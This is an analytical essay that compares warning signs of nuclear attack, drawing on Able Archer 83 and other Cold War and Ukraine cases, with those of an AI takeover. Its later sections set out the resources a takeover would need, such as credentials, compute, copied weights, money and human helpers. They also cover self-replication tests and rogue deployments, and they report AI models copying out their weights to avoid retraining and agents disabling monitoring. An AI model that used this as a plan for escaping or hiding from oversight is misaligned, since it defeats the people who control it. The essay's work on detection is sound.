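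Some entries describe steps that are hard to skip when preparing for nuclear war, such as taking bombs out of storage and loading them on aircraft that aren't normally on alert. Many others have ordinary explanations. They include blood donation campaigns, officials returning early from holiday, former presidents arriving in Washington, the mass slaughter of livestock, and large banks moving money to Switzerland. Another is the closing of the largest museums, "maybe under the pretext of repair work". Because the entry allows for a pretext, an officer who finds that a museum is under repair still can't rule out the closure as a warning sign.

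The catalogue contains no figures for how many cars are normal, how often blood drives happen in peacetime, or how many indicators together should cause alarm. A few entries exclude activity that is part of large NATO exercises. Another treats exercises as a possible pretext for keeping troops ready, much as Patton had advised American analysts to do in 1959.

Activity that was routine or had some other cause could easily match a list of warning signs. In late October 1983 Soviet intelligence officers noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London. The bases had tightened security because a Marine barracks in Beirut had been bombed. The messages were about the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

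In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. The exercises that autumn had some new features, including a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe and the transfer of commands from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones (National Security Archive, 2013).

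According to the National Security Archive, American signals intelligence showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Eastern Europe, had responded by going on an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to escalate. An official review later commended him but found that he had acted on instinct, without informed guidance.

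Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The argument that the danger was serious rests largely on that review, a secret 1990 report by a presidential advisory board. Perroots prompted it with a 1989 letter complaining that the intelligence agencies had not treated the episode seriously enough. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the report. The National Security Archive adds Soviet documents which, in its view, confirm that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of the autumn exercises.

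Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that this story is wrong, despite the many Western documents that support it. Using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, he found that RYaN was still little more than a research and development project in November 1983, and far from ready to warn of an attack. He also argues that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was a disguised attack and never considered striking first. Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time of the exercise, had told the head of East German intelligence in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Andropov said the Americans were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them.

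Defenders of the war-scare interpretation reply that some Soviet records remain closed, and that leaders may have discussed the matter at Andropov's hospital bedside without leaving minutes. This is possible, but the absence of minutes doesn't show what they discussed. The 1984 catalogue doesn't settle the question either, because it shows what the KGB was looking for the year after the exercise, which may differ from what its officers were reporting during it.

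Podvig writes that after a warning of attack, the Soviet General Staff would have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before leaders could order retaliation. Under this procedure, a frightening exercise would not have been enough to allow that order. But the procedure was for long-range forces, and the alert that worried Perroots involved aircraft in Eastern Europe.

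The evidence for an unusual Soviet alert is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that Soviet leaders were about to attack is weak. An accident or a matching American alert might still have made things worse, and nobody has found a good way to estimate how likely that was.

### The American alert of October 1969

Sometimes a state wants the other side to notice its preparations. In signalling, a state deliberately makes a costly move visible so that others will believe something they might not believe if it only said so. The cost is supposed to make the message credible, because a bluffing state might not be willing to bear it. This is close to Grabo's argument that an expensive build-up is good evidence of intent, except that a signalling state is counting on the other side to draw that conclusion.

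In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered the Pentagon to raise the readiness of American nuclear forces. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line October 11, 1969* reports that nuclear bombers were on higher alert for nearly three weeks. It also lists increased readiness among air defence forces, tactical aircraft and missile submarines in the Pacific, and warship manoeuvres in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described these steps in his order as a test of readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union.

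Most historians who have studied the alert connect it with Vietnam. The National Security Archive (2023) describes it as a way to show Washington's anger at Soviet support for North Vietnam and to push Moscow to get concessions from its ally. It was an example of Nixon's "madman theory", as he called it, that opponents would give way if they thought he might do something reckless. On 17 October his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

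Even so, the purpose of the alert is uncertain. State Department historians who worked from the classified record found no definitive explanation for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). A rival explanation involves China, which had fought border clashes with the Soviet Union that year. The encyclopaedia article *Operation Giant Lance* quotes Kissinger as writing in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" because of Soviet threats against China.

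Much less is known about the Soviet reaction. The alert didn't produce the concessions that Nixon wanted, and American troops went on fighting in Vietnam until 1973. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Newly released papers show Soviets didn’t bite on Nixon’s ‘madman strategy’* gives the usual verdict in its headline. Soviet analysts may have overlooked some of the activity, mistaken it for an exercise, or understood the threat and not believed it.

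The design of the alert made confusion likely. The measures had to be large enough for Moscow to notice but not so large that they looked like the start of an attack, and Nixon also wanted to hide them from the American public. He made no public threat to explain what the bombers had to do with Vietnam. Historians with access to secret American files can't be sure of the alert's purpose, so Soviet analysts watching airfields had little chance of working it out.

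### Ukraine, autumn 2022

In the autumn of 2022 President Putin suggested that Russia might use nuclear weapons in its war against Ukraine. Western governments were mainly concerned about short-range weapons, whose warheads Russia keeps in storage. *How the World Will Know If Russia Is Preparing to Launch a Nuke* (Newman, 2022) reported what officials said that October. Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, said that the United States had no indication that Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons imminently, and had seen no reason to change its own nuclear posture. Jeremy Fleming, head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said he would hope to see indicators if Russia began moving toward nuclear use, and that there was a "good chance" of detecting the preparations.

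Neither official listed the indicators in these statements, but outside experts were more specific. Eric Gomez of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, said that satellites and aircraft watching key sites could detect weapons being moved or dispersed. He expected the US government to publish any such evidence, as it had done with the Russian troop build-up before the invasion in February.

Podvig told Newman that Russia could take the weapons into a forest to prepare them, but that others could still detect them on the way there. He saw no reason for Russia to hide the move, since showing it would put pressure on Ukraine and its allies. If Russia did try to hide it, he thought neither country could be certain whether the Americans would see it. The timing made observation harder, because NATO was holding its annual nuclear exercise that week and Russia usually held its own in the same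 month.

Later accounts suggest that officials were more worried than these statements implied. CIA director William Burns said in September 2024 that he thought there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in autumn 2022. CNN reported in March 2024 that Western agencies had learned of Russian officials discussing a nuclear strike, and that Washington had prepared for the possibility but never detected Russia readying its nuclear forces. Officials were worried by what Russians were saying and by Russia's defeats on the battlefield. The lack of visible movement reassured them, but evidently not enough to stop the planning.

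Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and the public statements from October 2022 may have been accurate. But there may have been nothing to detect, so the case doesn't show that monitoring succeeded. A better test would be a movement of warheads that outsiders reported at the time and later confirmed.

### Judging intent and setting the threshold

The CIA study of Cuba also shows how uncertain it is to infer intent from movements, even a year later. Soviet forces had left missiles in the open before the crisis, although Moscow knew that American aircraft could photograph them. The CIA reasoned that Soviet leaders must have thought detection didn't matter much, probably because they expected the United States to accept the missiles, but it admitted that it couldn't prove this. The Soviet missile commander's report from December 1962 suggests carelessness instead. According to the National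 Security Archive's summary, he complained that the planners had done a poor job of reconnaissance and camouflage and didn't know local conditions. Both explanations may be partly right, and analysts can't tell from a photograph of an uncovered missile whether the people who left it there were confident or careless.

The lack of extra fences at Bejucal misled analysts for a related reason. The Soviet forces had to store the warheads somewhere, but they could do without the extra fences. Analysts who rule out a site because it lacks the usual security may be ruling out the very sites that someone has tried to hide.

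Lowering the threshold would have kept Bejucal on the list, along with many innocent places. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley's *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018) describes the same problem in modern systems for detecting nuclear explosions. Software that requires several sensors to agree before it issues a report raises fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss a real explosion. Similarly, people who think an attack is improbable look for a harmless explanation of the warning signs. On the morning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two American radar operators reported a very large group of aircraft, and headquarters told them that these were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley warn that an enemy could exploit this habit by deliberately causing false alarms, so that operators hesitate when the real attack comes.

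## What an AI would need before it could take control

Grabo could say what any attacking army had to do at a minimum because she had many wars to study. Nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover, so researchers have had to work out which resources an attempt would need. They have also begun to measure how well current models can get some of those resources.

### Covert and overt phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible sequence of an AI takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI first takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes far more intelligent than people. In the covert preparation phase, it develops a plan for reaching its long-term goals, and it may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. In the overt phase, it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide.

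Noticing the covert phase would give strategic warning, but noticing only the overt phase would give tactical warning at best, and probably too late, because in Bostrom's account the AI stops hiding only when people can no longer stop it. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay on a philosophy website, argues that the covert phase could be very long because an AI that doesn't age can be patient. But companies replace their models often, so an AI that waited would have to take steps to survive being replaced, and someone might notice those preparations.

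In Bostrom's account, the AI's leap in intelligence also comes before its preparations. An AI that began preparing earlier, while it still made basic mistakes, would be easier to catch.

### Six resources

An AI needs access to other computers before it can do much else. It would usually get this access with credentials, but it could also exploit a software flaw or get permission from a person. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the tools and opportunities within an AI's reach and what it has permission to do with them, and advises giving it only the permissions its task requires. A login normally leaves a record, but a login with a stolen password may look just like one by the password's owner. If a person granted the access, the only trace may be a changed setting.

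Every running copy of an AI also needs compute. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for some models whose weights anyone can download. The smaller ones run on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. That spending is far too small to reveal intent the way Grabo thought a military build-up did. The most capable models need much more hardware.

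Instead of renting chips, an AI could use its developer's or break into other people's. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that does its reasoning on machines it has already taken over. *Signals in the Noise* points out that an agent could also pay a commercial provider to run a model for it, and would then need neither its own chips nor a copy of any weights. Depending on the method, the traces would be bills, unusually busy chips or traffic to one of the few companies that run the best models.

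A copy of its weights elsewhere would protect an AI from being shut down and free it from its developer's monitoring. The files are large (one of the open models that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes), so copying them produces a noticeable transfer. An AI could avoid that transfer by using a model that is already public or by training a smaller model to imitate itself, but the substitute would probably be less capable and might not have the same goals.

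An AI would need money to pay for compute and for people's work. In the hypothetical case in *Signals in the Noise*, the agent earns its first cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws to companies that offer rewards for this. Payments leave records with banks and cloud providers, and many cryptocurrencies have public ledgers. An AI that steals its compute needs much less money.

People could do what software can't, such as signing for a delivery or repairing a machine, and they might not know they were working for an AI. Robots could replace some of them. Human helpers are risky because they can refuse, ask questions or go to the police. Two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have proposed exploiting this weakness by improving security elsewhere. In their view, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), this would force even a superintelligent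 AI to depend on methods that often fail or attract attention, such as persuading people.

Finally, an AI depends on physical systems. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He thinks an AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some might be enough for it to survive in one region. Building new power stations or robot factories would be about as visible as building a missile field, but taking over existing equipment would be much less visible. RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from use by a hostile AI. An AI could also leave people in charge of the power stations as long as they kept supplying it with electricity.

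### Three routes

An AI's route to control determines which of these resources it would have to acquire for itself. A copy of the AI might leave its developer's machines and run elsewhere. The AI might stay on those machines and misuse them. Or people might willingly give it power that it later uses against them.

| Resource | Escaped copy | AI misusing its developer's machines | AI that people put in charge |
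|---|---|---|---|
| Access and credentials | Needs them to get out and to enter other machines | Starts with some and may need more | People grant them |
| Compute | Has to rent or steal it | Uses its developer's | People provide it |
| Weights outside the developer | Needs a copy or a substitute model | Not needed | Not needed |
| Money and accounts | Needed, unless it steals compute | Little or none at first | Ordinary budgets pay |
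| Human helpers | Has to find them | Works with staff who may suspect nothing | Has willing users and officials |
| Physical systems | Has to gain influence over them | Has to extend its influence beyond the company | People connect it to them |

### A copy that leaves

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model called "rogue replication" in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Once an agent is spreading by itself, people have to disable every copy to stop it.

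The standard test of an AI's ability to replicate itself is RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025. It covers obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, running them on new compute, and remaining on that compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts. But RepliBench tests each skill separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence.

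Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that the five best models were good at obtaining compute and money but struggled to install themselves on the compute and keep their access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that systems at the time could not combine all the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world.

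Other tests define replication more broadly. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) counts copying a file on the same machine as a low level of self-replication and copying it to a neighbouring machine as a higher one. Eight models succeeded on 65 per cent of the combinations of model and task. A success rate for "self-replication" therefore means little without a description of what the model had to copy and where.

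In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server, find the login details, and install a working copy of a model along with the software that turns it into an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Every run used the weights of Qwen, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. The Claude and GPT models also installed Qwen's weights, and had no access to their own.

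| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 48 | 16 (33%) |

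These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and the larger Qwen model in 77 of 124. Breaking in was usually easier than copying the model. In the 47 runs where the larger Qwen model went ahead, it gained full control of the server 30 times but produced only nine working copies. Many of the other attempts failed when the agent handed the copying over to a second agent.

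The copies could also copy themselves. The researchers started the smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them, and the agent knew the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding a vulnerable server with powerful enough chips. The experiment shows that models can complete the sequence under easy conditions, but not how far a copy would get on the open internet. The models tested are also already several months old.

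Each success left traces, including a large file transfer, unusual chip activity, and a new program running a model. Installing a model on a server for ordinary work leaves most of the same traces.

Air and colleagues measured whether models can replicate when told to, not whether they would do it unprompted. AISI has found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but researchers have provoked some in experiments. In one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus learned from documents added to its training that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and their work was under pressure.

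It can be hard to tell why an AI agent copies itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to keep a service running while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. An agent that copies itself in this test may be trying to survive, or it may just be trying to keep the service running.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its lowest grade, because the only two studies it included on the subject had conflicting results. The review covers systems up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the more capable models in the Palisade test. That test addresses the complaint that nobody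 had tried the whole sequence, but it used artificial servers, so its results may not carry over to real conditions. The review found the same weakness in nearly all the evidence it covered.

Two leading developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

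### An AI that stays where it is

An AI inside its developer's network already has powerful chips and its own weights nearby. It could start unapproved agents or use compute meant for other work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". METR assessed the risk of one inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

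METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

This kind of preparation leaves traces in the company's own records. Outsiders can't photograph an unapproved agent on an approved chip, much as they can't see what a silo crew is doing. METR could look only because the companies invited it, on much weaker terms than those of an arms control treaty. Any company could have left the project without the public finding out, and could redact confidential information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. Its findings are still the best public evidence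 about this route, but they cover a single month.

An AI could also do harm without a rogue deployment. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible catastrophes by whether they involve one. In those that don't, the AI causes the damage while doing its assigned work, using access that people have given it. *Signals in the Noise* treats this as the more urgent case to watch for, because AI systems already have the abilities it requires.

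### Power that people hand over

An AI could take over using authority that people wanted it to have and could at first take back. The takeover would occur only when the AI used its position against their wishes and they could no longer withdraw that authority. Nothing illicit has to happen before then. The preparations would be contracts, budgets and new permissions, and the people who approved them might be pleased with the results.

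Companies and governments may delegate more to AI because they fear falling behind competitors who do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that governments might hand over power in one of seven critical domains to deal with a crisis. Oversight can also weaken unintentionally. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described operators who check an AI's output less carefully once it has proved useful, and who gradually give it decisions they never meant to give up. Gruetzemacher adds that people might lose the skills to manage without AI, or fail to agree on switching it off.

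Stix and colleagues call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be a malfunction or an AI with the wrong goals. They think society is likely to reach this state unless it manages the pressures carefully. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate when this would happen.

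An AI with standing permission to run something important doesn't have to acquire that permission before misusing it, so there is no such step for outsiders to observe. Similarly, the Soviet Union kept warheads on missiles in silos, so outsiders could not watch for convoys delivering them.

There would still be plenty of traces. *Signals in the Noise* suggests looking at procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, many of which are public. It rates them as easy to collect but only moderately useful, since they mostly show that an organisation is using more AI. It also recommends watching how people respond to the AI. Suppose engineers at a water company used to overrule their AI forty times a month and now never do. The AI may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by inserting some bad recommendations and seeing whether anyone rejects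 them.

### Would a takeover need visible physical steps?

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the most detailed attempt to work out what an AI would physically have to do to kill everyone. It examines how an AI might exploit three commonly feared threats (nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change) and whether any could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, explains the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

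Nuclear war probably couldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by having a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases produced, if it evaded international monitoring.

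According to Vermeer, an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and keep operating without people, since some would survive the initial attack. All of this would be extremely hard, and none of it could happen by accident. Control of chemical plants, human accomplices and machines that run without people would all leave evidence for investigators, though Vermeer doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice it in time.

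*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, argues against RAND that an AI could gain control first and then take as long as it liked over anything else, including human extinction. It says that those who seize power seldom kill everyone, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI might also steal money and use it to hire people for any physical work.

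One reader objected that this unfairly changes the standard, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is a fair defense of RAND, but the Observatory's threshold is more relevant to warning, since people would need to act before they lost control. The Observatory's example of the Dutch surrender is weaker support for its case. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already crossed the border, and the bombing persuaded them because they could see what else Germany could do. An AI without visible forces would have to make its threats credible in some other way.

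*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people probably wouldn't get a warning they could use. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes beforehand, so any earlier disaster would come from a much weaker AI. People could then blame the disaster on something else, such as a terrorist who used the AI. Smaller signs, such as models trying to escape in laboratory tests, are easy to dismiss as artificial, and people get used to them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a clear shock would produce a sensible response, since the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

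They allow for physical steps but argue that nobody would recognise them in time or act on them. The warning about Chinese forces in Korea failed this way in 1950. Their argument depends heavily on there being no long period when an AI is capable enough to attempt a takeover but not to succeed. METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment but not defend it well suggests that such a period may exist, at least for the early steps. The finding doesn't show how long the period would last or whether companies would disclose a failed attempt.

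A scenario from another RAND report can test these positions. In it, AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Suppose the AI threatens to cut off a country's water and electricity unless the government obeys it.

If the AI intends to kill everyone, it has to meet Vermeer's requirements. It must replace the people who maintain the power stations, so it needs many capable robots and factories to repair them. If these don't already exist, building them would take years and satellites could photograph the work. If the country has already installed the robots for its own purposes, there would be much less warning.

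If the AI's goal is only to be obeyed, as the Observatory expects, it can leave the engineers at their posts. The pumps and power lines are already in place, and many have computers that accept remote commands. The AI needs access to those computers before it makes the threat, but no equipment has to be moved. The signs would be in the utilities' login records and software updates, and there might be none if the utilities had put the AI in charge themselves.

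Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the AI to wait until it was sure to win, so the threat might be the first thing anyone noticed. But blacking out the whole country would also stop the AI's own data centres there. To keep running, it would first need copies abroad or a separate power supply, and acquiring either could leave a trace. The government would also be in a stronger position if engineers could disconnect the computers and run the pumps by hand.

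## Why an AI's preparations are harder to recognise

An AI that planned to cut off a country's water could prepare almost entirely on computers, whereas a state that takes nuclear warheads out of storage has to put them on trucks or trains. This difference supports an argument that people would get less warning of an AI takeover than of a nuclear attack. It has five premises:

1. Using nuclear weapons usually requires large physical movements beforehand.
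2. Outsiders can see these movements.
3. The movements have few innocent explanations.
4. An AI's preparations would be mostly digital, and each step could be quick.
5. The steps would look like ordinary work.

The argument is broadly right about warheads in storage, but every premise has exceptions. It also leaves out who is watching and whether the attacker wants to hide, which may matter just as much.

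### Movements that outsiders can see

Missiles in silos and on patrolling submarines are the main exception, because they hardly need to move. A state would probably disperse its other forces first, but it wouldn't have to, so the contrast with AI is clearest for weapons in storage. An AI that still had to obtain computers and money might even give more warning than a silo crew, which already has everything it needs.

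Observers can get warning of nuclear preparations without seeing every step. During the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts never located the warheads in Cuba, but finding the missile sites was enough for President Kennedy to act. Observers also know roughly where to look, because Russia has few enough storage sites for a government to photograph them regularly.

Nuclear forces often move for innocent reasons, but analysts can list those reasons and check each one. Exercises, for example, are usually scheduled in advance. Nobody could list all the innocent reasons a programmer, or an agent working for one, might log in to a server at night.

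### Quick steps in a slow takeover

A takeover might take years, which is one objection to the claim that an AI could prepare quickly. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI to the slow and uncertain spread of damage in a nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the policy researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili also expects people to lose control gradually, but she thinks the most dangerous case is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. A slow process gives people more time, but they still have to recognise what is happening.

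Individual steps could be quick even in a slow takeover. A convoy may be on the road for hours, while a login takes seconds. In the Palisade experiment, copies of a model spread between countries within hours.

However, a digital step such as a login can leave a log entry that investigators find months later, whereas a satellite that passes over an hour late has missed the convoy for good. The entry helps only if the operator kept it, the intruder didn't alter it, and somebody has a reason to look.

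### What state hackers have shown

State hackers are a closer precedent for an AI than missile crews because they also prepare on computers, often with other people's credentials. In *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019) reported that NATO agencies and governments were generally dissatisfied that their cyber defence was mostly reactive. They adapted the methods that American intelligence agencies had used to warn of other threats, then tried them on a campaign of 14 November 2018, in which the Russian hacking group APT29 sent deceptive emails to American government agencies, think tanks and businesses. The adapted method can organise the evidence from a past attack, but it won't necessarily warn of the next one.

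Analysts using this approach choose indicators partly by asking what a hacking group can do. MeriTalk's *INSA releases framework for better cyber threat sharing* describes a similar framework from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association, which breaks an expected attack into indicators that defenders can monitor continuously. Defenders can study a hacking group's earlier attacks when choosing indicators, but there has been no AI takeover attempt to learn from.

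The most relevant case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. In February 2024 the United States and several allies warned that it had broken into American water, transport, energy and communications systems. Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024) reports that the group exploited flaws in routers, firewalls and remote-access software, and relied heavily on stolen administrator credentials to stay inside. The joint advisory, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, reports that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Using valid accounts helped it remain undiscovered, because an intruder who logs in with an administrator's password looks like the administrator on the victim's systems.

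American investigators eventually judged with high confidence that the Volt Typhoon hackers were positioning themselves to reach the equipment that runs physical processes. TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* explains that the activity didn't fit espionage. Grabo reasons similarly about military build-ups, though from their expense rather than from access with no other plausible use. *Cyber Red Flags* (Herpig, 2025) lists positioning for civilian disruption as one of seven warning signs of irresponsible state operations. Investigators may be able to spot suspicious AI agents in the same way, by checking whether an agent's task explains its access. For example, writing advertisements doesn't explain why an agent has obtained a login for the company's backup servers.

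American intelligence agencies used a contested surveillance tool to detect the intrusions, according to Nextgov's *Chinese hackers embedded in U.S. networks for years, pre-positioning for future attacks* (2024), so the victims don't seem to have found them on their own. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners then urged other infrastructure operators to search their networks for similar activity.

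Volt Typhoon shows that preparations of this kind can go unrecognised for years, even though they leave records and governments are looking for them. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody can count intrusions that are still hidden. An AI developer is also in a different position from the victims, because it owns the machines and can decide in advance what to record about its agents.

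### How false alarms hide a real preparation

If an AI's preparations look like ordinary work, any signal that detects them will also flag a lot of ordinary work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI at some company is preparing a takeover in 1 week out of every 10,000, and that a monitoring signal, such as an agent using a credential that nobody gave it, appears in 95 per cent of those weeks.

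How much the signal reveals depends on how often it appears in the other weeks. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a real preparation, once the signal has appeared, as

P = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance of a preparation in any given week, d is the chance that the signal catches it, and f is the chance of a false alarm in a week without one. The calculation is easier to follow with counts. A million weeks would include 100 with a preparation, and the signal would appear in 95 of them. The other 999,900 weeks produce the false alarms.

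| False alarm rate | Preparations caught | False alarms | Chance that a signal means a real preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | About 49% |

About 99 in 100 alarms would therefore be false even if a signal caught 95 per cent of preparations and gave a false alarm in only 1 per cent of weeks without them. Catching every preparation would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help far more.

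Requiring two signals also improves the odds that an alarm is real. If each catches 95 per cent of preparations and has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and the two are independent, seeing both in the same week raises the chance of a real preparation to about 47 per cent. But signals on a company's network are seldom independent. In the week before a product launch, engineers may use more chips, ask for more permissions and move more files, all for the same harmless reason.

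Nobody knows p, the share of weeks in which preparations occur. If it were 1 in 100, alerts from even the signal with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would be correct only about half the time. People who disagree about how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alert.

The best reply to this pessimism is probably that a 1 per cent chance may still be enough to act on. Companies can tolerate many more false alarms than governments watching for missiles can. Mistaking an exercise for an attack might lead a government to start a war, whereas a company that mistakes a busy agent for a hostile one loses only an afternoon's work by pausing it and reading the logs.

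AI companies can tolerate only so many false alarms. A company that monitors 1,000 agents separately, each with a 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given week, would get about ten false alarms a week. Staff who have investigated more than 500 harmless alerts in a year may well treat the next one as harmless too, much as headquarters did with the radar report at Pearl Harbor.

### A company watching its own machines

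Rival states watch each other's nuclear forces with their own satellites and listening stations, and they don't need permission. The company that runs an AI is best placed to notice the AI's preparations. It can record every command an agent gives and every file it opens, and it can stop the agent. No government has ever had this much access to a rival's missile forces, or the ability to shut them down. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI takeover would always give less warning than a nuclear war.

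The advantage depends on the records being complete and on someone reading them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment before July's intrusion, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, good records were not enough to make OpenAI respond in time. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

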